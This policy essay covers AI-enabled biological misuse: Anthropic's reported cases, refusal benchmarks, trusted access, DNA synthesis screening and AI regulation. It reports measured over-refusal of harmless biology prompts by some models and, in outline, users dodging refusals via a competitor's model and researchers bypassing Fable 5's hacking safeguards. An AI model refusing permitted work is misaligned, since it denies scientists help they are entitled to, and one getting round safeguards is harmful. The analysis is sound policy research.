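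Experts drew different conclusions from the cases. Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence who saw the report before its release, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI (quoted in Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from the report how, or whether, the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The viruses and other agents involved already threaten public health, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. A link to a military institute isn't either, since the American armed forces also study infectious diseases to protect their troops.

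The scientists' efforts to hide who they were look more suspicious. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says researchers may also hide their identities just to get the best tools for their work and careers. To tell the difference, he would want to know what a scientist had published, who paid for the work and whether the country had an active weapons programme. Koblentz's caution is better supported by the published evidence than Weber's certainty, because every fact Anthropic disclosed fits both explanations. Weber may know things Anthropic left out, but readers can't judge whether he does.

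Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching the attempts and publishing them, but objected that all of this was voluntary and that no American policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks on a national scale. Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of this kind about its own platform. Other companies may have had no such cases, may not have looked, or may have looked and kept quiet. A voluntary system discourages companies from looking for cases and disclosing them, because disclosure brings alarming headlines.

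### Blocked in one place, helped in another

Safeguards appear to have worked in one of the cases but not in another. In the first, a researcher planning work on a dangerous virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on Anthropic's better models limited the researcher to its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies. In the second, a platform that served dozens of life scientists sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

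The value of a refusal is the difference between the help the user would have got and the help they get instead. Suppose a project would take 12 months without AI, six with the restricted model's help and nine with a competitor's. (These numbers, like those in the next example, are invented.) A refusal that sends the user to the competitor still delays the project by three months, half the delay if there were no competitor. We don't know the real figures for the platform. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model received the requests or whether it answered them.

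The researcher who had to use weaker models is the best published example of a safeguard limiting how much AI helped someone, but the estimate of how little help the researcher got is Anthropic's own. This kind of protection also weakens as a company's weakest models improve with each generation, because next year's may give the help that this year's classifiers block. To keep the same protection, the company has to extend its classifiers to cheaper models as they become more capable, which will affect more customers.

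A company can't stop its competitors from answering requests that it refuses. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI companies, which gives them a chance to refuse the same requests, and a shared minimum standard would further reduce the differences in what companies refuse. People refused by every company could still use open-weight models. But the scientists in these cases went to some trouble to use American closed models, presumably because they thought those models were better than the ones they could download.

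### Why a classifier can't read intent

Anthropic's classifier let both toxin projects continue largely unimpeded, and the company says it intended this. It built the classifier to stop novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons.

A stricter classifier would have stopped them, along with everyone else who does similar work for good reasons. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist send the same request, the classifier has to treat both alike. Developers can make it better at recognising a dangerous subject, but the text often doesn't include the purpose of the research, and people with bad intentions have good reason to leave it out. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that nobody announces "in a comic book kind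 of way" that they want to build a weapon to kill everybody.

Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Anthropic says that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat organisation thought they were doing basic or defensive work. If asked what the research was for, they would have honestly given a wrong answer.

The company therefore needs information about the person as well as the request. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a sensitive subject and ten of them plan to cause harm. Blocking the subject stops all ten but also refuses 9,990 honest people, while allowing it helps everyone, including the ten. Now suppose the company checks each person's identity, employer and purpose, and the check admits 95% of the honest people and one of the ten. The company then helps about 9,490 honest people and one dangerous person. A classifier that uses only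 the text of the requests could not achieve this if all 10,000 read the same.

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that trusted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It would still filter the most dangerous content, and it wants to keep some record of what customers do so that it can identify misuse. Keeping records has a drawback for honest users, since a drug company may not want anyone to store its unpublished research. Anthropic says other companies have taken similar steps with their frontier biology models.

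Trusted access should work well against lone amateurs, who have no laboratory, no employer in the field and no plausible reason for asking. It is much less reliable against a government, which can give its scientists jobs at real institutes. At least some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases had such jobs. A company could keep such scientists out only by rejecting whole institutions or countries, as Weber wants for researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. That would also exclude those countries' vaccine researchers. No reasonable check would have excluded Bruce Ivins, the Army microbiologist whom American investigators blamed for the anthrax letters.

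### What over-blocking costs

Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology requests. In May 2026, Weidener and Brkić gave 19 frontier models the same biological research prompts for *RefusalBench*. The most permissive refused 0.1% of them and the strictest refused 94.6%. Some prompts were deliberately dual-use, so a refusal wasn't always a mistake, but the developers of those two models can't both be right about which requests are dangerous.

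A model's refusals could be predicted from the company behind it but not from the country it came from. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models that people reached through Anthropic's service as for the rest. If the other models refused 10% of prompts, odds 21 times as high would mean refusing about 70%. The true ratio is very uncertain because the sample included so few models. One way of calculating it gives a range from about 6 to 78, though even 6 would be a big difference.

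Models that refuse more often are not necessarily better at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and Brkić measured this ability with Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, which suggests that most of its extra refusals were of harmless prompts.

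Strict safeguards don't have to have this effect. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous and benign questions, and found that models can refuse more of the dangerous ones without refusing more biology questions in general. Most of the models answered the large majority of benign questions, and most also gave substantive answers to some dangerous ones. Questions that are neither clearly benign nor clearly dangerous are harder to handle, and *BioTIER* calls for more work on the boundary between benign and dangerous information.

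*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on longer biological tasks. These systems refused a significant share of routine research and still missed many hidden threats, because refusals followed the wording of a request more closely than the biology behind it. Developers could therefore make today's safeguards both more secure and more convenient. The paper also argues that a service for verified life scientists should have a different standard from a chatbot open to anyone, which supports Anthropic's case for trusted access.

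The anonymous biologist, writing as a user, says that Fable 5's safeguards at release blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The post gives no figures, and its sponsor, Mechanize, sells training environments to AI companies. But the complaint is consistent with the high refusal rates that Weidener and Brkić measured in earlier Claude models.

None of these studies measured how much the refusals delayed research. A refusal delays a biologist by a minute if another model answers the question, and perhaps by weeks if no other model can. Competing models therefore make refusals less harmful to scientists but also less useful against attackers. Both the benefit and the drawback of refusals are largest when one company's model is far ahead of the others.

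In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell warn that restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use by more than it reduces misuse, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They think a restriction is warranted when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Narrow refusals like those introduced with ASL-3 do well on this test, because the potential harm is enormous and hardly any honest user needs step-by-step help with a known weapon. Whether other measures are enough depends on the controls on materials and laboratories, and nobody in the debate claims that those controls are complete.

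Broad filters on dual-use biology work poorly because refusing most of a subject mainly affects the people who work on it, nearly all of whom are honest. Trusted access programmes make the same restriction much easier to justify, provided that scientists can get into them. If approval takes months or goes only to famous institutions, the restriction is nearly as blunt as it was without the programme, and it might also delay people building defences.

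### Anthropic pauses its releases

On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by CyberScoop. The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

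In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which some news reports confused with the pause in releases. Lotz (2026) distinguishes the two in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The training delay is meant mainly to give the company time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. The pause in releases matters more for biological misuse, because a model can't help members of the public who have no access to it.

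A release pause is the bluntest restriction because it delays cancer researchers as long as terrorists. It is easier to defend if it is short and produces better classifiers, since a model released with crude ones might refuse legitimate biologists for months. The developer can still give a few trusted users access during the pause. However, a pause by Anthropic cannot hold back its competitors. The closest are rarely more than a few months behind, so a long pause would protect the public only if they paused too or had good enough safeguards.

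Much of the criticism came from people who want AI to advance far more slowly. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. In his group's model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's claim that Anthropic leads a "Race to the Top" on safety. He considers the company's idea of the top "woefully inadequate" and argues that its race towards superintelligence makes others race too.

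These critics mostly worry about losing control of future AI, and Lifland's estimate is about training, so neither objection shows that the release pause was a mistake. Mowshowitz grants that, for today's systems, safeguards solve most of the problems in practice.

Others doubt Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared earlier in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei describes the company's delays as costly, yet its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after his announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to do much damage, so the delays are weaker evidence that Anthropic is making a sacrifice. But a restriction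 can still protect people even if it costs the company little.

Anthropic also decides for itself when its classifiers are good enough to end the pause. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block a release that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees. He expects many disputed decisions, but thinks trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products is worse.

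## What can be controlled outside the AI model?

When one AI model refuses to help, a person can try another. But a DNA company that rejects a suspicious order blocks the purchase whether the plan came from Claude, a downloaded model or a library book. The argument that the technology is coming anyway therefore only partly applies to controls on materials and defences against disease, because they would still work if every AI model were freely available.

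Controls outside the model would also stop more people if open-weight models caught up. In an invented example, 100 people try to cause harm, 60 using a model with safeguards and 40 using one without. If refusals stop half of the first group, 70 people remain, and a check on materials that catches half of those stops 35. If open-weight models catch up and all 100 people switch to them, refusals stop nobody and the same check stops 50.

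Controls on materials only partly avoid the replaceability argument, because it applies to suppliers too. A DNA company that refuses an order may lose it to a competitor. But a supplier has premises, staff and equipment, and has to deliver every order to somebody, so governments can regulate it much more easily than a file that thousands of people have already copied. Controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons also rely on suppliers being easier to regulate.

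### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy DNA and RNA (nucleic acids) made to a sequence they specify, which they use to develop vaccines and do basic research. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the requested sequence with sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins, and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. A match needn't lead to a refusal, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a legitimate reason for its order.

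Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology was dual-use. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened their orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

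Voluntary screening puts the companies that do it at a disadvantage. They pay for software and staff, and their customers wait longer and fill in more forms. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, while everyone shares the safety its competitors pay for. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, call this a classic free-rider problem. A law that binds every supplier would remove the disadvantage, which helps explain why several large DNA companies have asked for one.

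Screening also has to keep up with AI. Researchers found a weakness involving AI-designed sequences and helped repair it, and major suppliers updated their methods.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It replaces a 2024 framework that also tied screening to federal research money but relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. President Trump had ordered a revision in May 2025, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the new policy came 15 months after his deadline.

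The policy applies to anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research, including organisations that get the money through another grantee. They will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified companies called Adherent Suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of these companies, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

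To get on the list, a supplier has to send orders through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It also has to check its customers' identity and legitimacy, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test both the screening services and the suppliers. The screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting won't depend only on the company that wants to make the sale.

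Benchtop machines are harder to control, because a laboratory that owns one can make DNA without placing an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also take action under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government. These penalties give university administrators a strong reason to watch what their scientists buy.

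The requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, includes experts' reactions. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but also to give universities' biosafety officers a huge amount of extra work.

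### Everyone without a federal grant

NSTM-6 doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The lone attacker who worries Amodei probably isn't doing funded research at all, so the estimate doesn't capture the whole problem. The penalties work on people with grants to lose, and those people already have employers and colleagues watching them.

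The policy may still affect other buyers indirectly. A supplier that wants federally funded customers needs a working screening system, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Esvelt hopes companies will do this. NTI replies that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

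The leaders of the main AI companies had already asked Congress for something broader. In June, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter also asks suppliers to record orders so that investigators can trace a threat that initial screening missed, and argues that knowing that orders can be traced would deter some people.

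Executives of DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies also signed the letter, so it isn't just AI companies recommending rules for another industry. Another signatory, Sayash Kapoor, has argued that critics of open AI models should first show how much risk the models add. The letter describes the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats as "genuinely mixed" and points out that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. People can support screening even if they think chatbots are useless to terrorists, and they have an extra reason to support it if they think restrictions on chatbots are futile.

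Two bills with support from both parties would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House bill is H.R. 10197. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) argues for such a law on the grounds of economic interests, security and the industry's own expertise.

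NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whoever the customer is. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening services. The letter asked Congress to act in its current session. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and NTI now hopes for a law early in that Congress.

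Mehta and Hopkins warn that congressional gridlock can stop even popular bills, and that large suppliers could benefit from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. They suggest encouraging more independent screening services, so that small companies can buy checks instead of building their own systems.

### Europe, Britain and New Zealand

Other governments have chosen different people to bind and different ways to enforce the rules.

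| Place | Status | Who has to comply | Consequence of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of research funding for up to five years |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
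| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary | None |
| New Zealand | Bill before parliament, but stalled | Suppliers, under a regulator's oversight | Criminal or regulatory offences set by the bill |

The European proposal would cover the buyers that NSTM-6 leaves out, because it binds sellers regardless of who paid for the research. It would require companies to report suspicious transactions, benchtop machines to include screening, and member states to audit suppliers according to risk. Britain's guidance has much the same scope, including customers and benchtop machines, but carries no penalties. Few people object to New Zealand's screening rules, but they are part of a wider bill on gene technology that has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms.

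Most of the world has no such rules. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and suppliers differ in how many orders they handle, so the figure doesn't show how much of the world's synthetic DNA goes unchecked. They think suppliers usually fail to screen because of a lack of policy, money or clear rules, not because they oppose it. They recommend helping suppliers start with basic checks, because demanding the most advanced system might discourage small companies from taking part at all.

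A large market's rules can also affect suppliers abroad. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to follow American law to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers belong to the industry's international consortium and say they follow its standards. A government's restrictions can therefore do some good without every other government's agreement, as long as suppliers want to sell to its customers.

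Some of the people who have worked hardest on DNA screening doubt that it will always be enough. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, while keeping DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) accept that AI and other technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say Sentinel would then give it a lower priority. Sentinel is already starting a programme on other physical controls, beginning with companies that do laboratory work for customers, automated laboratories and the supply of biological materials. It also wants better ways to report signs of misuse to the police.

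### Limiting the damage

Some defences are meant for attacks that prevention fails to stop. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides American defence into prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience. Deterrence usually means threatening to punish an attacker or making an attack unlikely to succeed. Resilience can also deter, because an enemy has less to gain from starting an outbreak if the country can contain it quickly and keep working.

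Resilience should be better at deterring a government with a military aim than somebody who simply wants to kill people. But a resilient country will lose fewer lives in an attack by either, and also in a natural epidemic.

Early detection is valuable because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, health officials who notice an outbreak 15 days sooner face one-eighth as many cases. They can look for unusual illness in hospital records, or for traces of a pathogen in wastewater, without knowing whether anyone released it on purpose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues examine where existing monitoring systems failed during COVID-19. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of threat.

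Attribution means working out who was responsible. It supports deterrence by punishment, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear. It can also prevent a government from retaliating against the wrong country, or from treating a natural outbreak as an attack. But investigators took more than a year to link the Oregon commune to its salmonella attack, and the Justice Department closed the anthrax case more than eight years after the letters. Suppliers' records would give investigators another place to look, which is a benefit of screening even when it doesn't stop an order.

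Many vaccines and drugs work against only one disease or a few, so a government that stockpiles them has to guess what it will face. Respirators and cleaner indoor air reduce the spread of almost any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has seen before. Even imperfect protection can help a lot. If each patient would otherwise infect two people, cutting transmission by 30% lowers that to 1.4, and an outbreak that starts from a single case produces about 29 new cases in the tenth round of infection instead of 1,024. That gives more time to develop a vaccine, provided that the equipment is in the right places and people agree to use it.

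These measures do much less against a chemical attack or a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. Most of the harm in such an attack comes from the initial exposure, so trained emergency workers and prompt treatment matter more.

### Putting defence first

Differential technology development means advancing protective technology before dangerous technology. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2002. It suits people who accept that a dangerous capability will arrive eventually, because they need to influence only the order in which technologies arrive.

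If a dangerous capability will be freely available in two years and a good defence against it will be ready in five, the world will be exposed for three years. Getting the defence a year sooner or delaying the capability by a year would cut this to two years, and doing both would cut it to one. Since either measure shortens the exposure equally, the sensible policy is to start with whichever costs less, and then consider doing the other as well.

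Governments already slow some research in line with this principle. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy that restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research abroad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with an approach that considers an experiment's possible consequences.

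It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. Research on how a virus infects people may lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and an AI model that understands the research could help with either. The principle is easiest to apply to things of little use to an attacker, such as respirators, air filters and wastewater monitoring, and much harder to apply to a general model of biology.

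### Defence instead of limits on AI?

Some people would go further and shift money and attention from limits on AI models to physical controls and defences. The newsletter Hyperdimensional took this position on DNA controls, and Helen Toner's case for using the time before a capability spreads to adapt also lends it support. A respirator protects people whether the attacker uses an open-weight model or Claude. It doesn't stop an honest biologist from getting an answer, and it would be useful in the next natural pandemic even if no AI-assisted attack ever happened. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many tools, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness for pandemics of any origin.

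Some of this work is also badly neglected. Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. A modest amount of money could do a lot in a field that small, whereas another employee at a large AI company might add little.

The argument against relying on defence alone is that it takes too long. RAND estimated that the hardest defences would take more than four years, while open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Governments also tend to lose interest between emergencies. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests before its next release, without waiting for a parliamentary vote.

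AI may also speed up offence before it speeds up defence. Vaccines are slow to test and distribute, even if AI designs them, while an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval or the public's trust and only has to succeed once. But attackers have to do slow laboratory work too, and the Active Site trial found little benefit from AI there. Defenders have far more scientists, money and equipment. Nobody has good evidence about which side will gain first. This uncertainty is a reason not to rely on defence alone, because a failure of defence would be very hard to reverse.

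The choice between the two is also partly false, because developers pay for most of the safeguards on their own models, and cancelling those safeguards wouldn't add respirators to government stockpiles. Lawmakers' attention is scarcer, and a legislature that spends a year arguing about AI may never get to DNA screening. But Congress could pass a screening law without settling anything about AI models, as the signatories of the June letter evidently understood. *Deterrence by Resilience* covers AI models, biological data and DNA screening together under prevention, and includes detection and response in the same plan.

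Limits on models can give defenders a head start. If vaccine researchers get a powerful model through trusted access a year before anyone can download an equivalent, they gain a year, although a badly run access programme would waste much of it. Without any limits, attackers and defenders would get each new model on the same day.

### Accidents

Most people who use AI for biology don't want to hurt anyone, but they can still have accidents. In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a Soviet military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to laboratory safety.

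GovAI expects AI to let more people attempt more ambitious experiments, faster. Some will be hobbyists, new companies or poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Accidents could then increase even if existing laboratories became no less careful. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, we should expect ten accidents. Adding 2,000 less experienced laboratories with a 2% chance each raises the total to 50. (These numbers are invented, and most real accidents harm few people.)

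The inevitability argument has little force against safety rules, because well-meaning people have no reason to seek a supplier or model that lets them skip a safety course unless the course is slow or expensive. GovAI therefore proposes attaching safety conditions to things honest laboratories want. Developers could ask for proof of safety training before granting access to the most capable biological models. Insurers, investors and funders could check a laboratory's standards before insuring or funding it.

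GovAI also wants a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI, so that laboratories can learn from each other's mistakes. Laboratories will report to it only if they don't expect reporting to harm them. Automated laboratories would need their own containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment stops until a person has reviewed it. Somebody has to set these conditions in advance, because a machine won't stop on its own when something looks wrong, as a human technician might.

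Some of these measures would also hinder deliberate misuse. A laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous materials is less likely to spill them and more likely to notice a theft, and safety inspections can reveal unauthorised work. Such measures will do less to stop a skilled employee with authorised access or a person working in secret. GovAI presents laboratory safety as a foundation for the other defences, not a substitute for measures aimed at the worst attacks.

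## What can governments require of AI developers?

AI companies mostly choose their own safeguards. The European Union and some American states now impose legal duties on the largest developers, mainly to look for dangerous abilities in their models and disclose how they handle them. Giving governments the power to stop a release is more controversial. In June 2026 the American government stopped one without a settled procedure for doing so.

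### What the law already requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they check for catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

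SB 53 doesn't specify which biology tests a company must run or what result would be too dangerous, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. The law mainly stops companies from promising one thing and doing another. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar requirements on mostly the same companies but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency legislation.

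The EU's AI Act is stricter than California's law. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and it applies regardless of the developer's revenue or whether the weights are open. The European Commission can already order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and Americans are debating a similar power.

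| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
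| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce risks, protect models from theft, report incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its signatories have to assess the risk that their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it, and the Commission takes the Code into account when it judges how non-signatories comply.

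GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, argues that developers still have too much discretion. They use different tests, baselines and reporting formats, so regulators can't easily compare their results. They also pay less consistent attention to trusted access programmes than to the versions they sell to everyone, even though trusted users may get a model with fewer biology safeguards, as Mythos users do. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a specified response to each capability threshold.

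All the thresholds in the table depend on computing power. Biological design tools usually need far less of it than large language models, so most of these tools fall outside the rules, however capable they are in biology.

### Washington's position

No federal law requires AI developers to test their models for biological or chemical risks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, told officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

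The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) determines which models qualify by their hacking ability alone, which officials measure with a classified test. A model that was outstanding at virology but ordinary at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also specifies that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

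The White House accord of 29 September covers biosecurity but is voluntary too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

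Congress has debated stricter rules without passing any. A 269-page House draft from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

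Companies prefer one national rule to many state ones, and regular audits would be more demanding than California's disclosure rules. But if Congress preempted (overrode) state laws and the federal audits turned out to be weak, states would have to wait three years to make up for them with their own laws.

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and a Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from the Democratic senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The president's opposition to regulation made agreement harder, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront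 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Smith (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*) thinks November's midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not to an end of the patchwork of state laws.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, his administration forced a commercial model off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June. On 11 June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud supplier, told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

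A source at Anthropic told Axios that on the afternoon of 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

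The dispute was about software, not biology, and the two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

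The two sides were partly using different baselines. Anthropic made a marginal risk argument, comparing what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable with what other models could do. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos. Without an agreed baseline, both sides could be right about the facts and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

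Export controls were also badly suited to preventing misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a dangerous American could have kept using Fable while a British vaccine researcher lost access. Rules against misuse should depend on what a model can do and who has a legitimate need for it.

A government may have to act within hours, for example if someone shows that a public model can guide amateurs through building a working weapon. Having no procedure in June didn't slow the government down, but it left Anthropic with no standard to meet and no specific evidence to answer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

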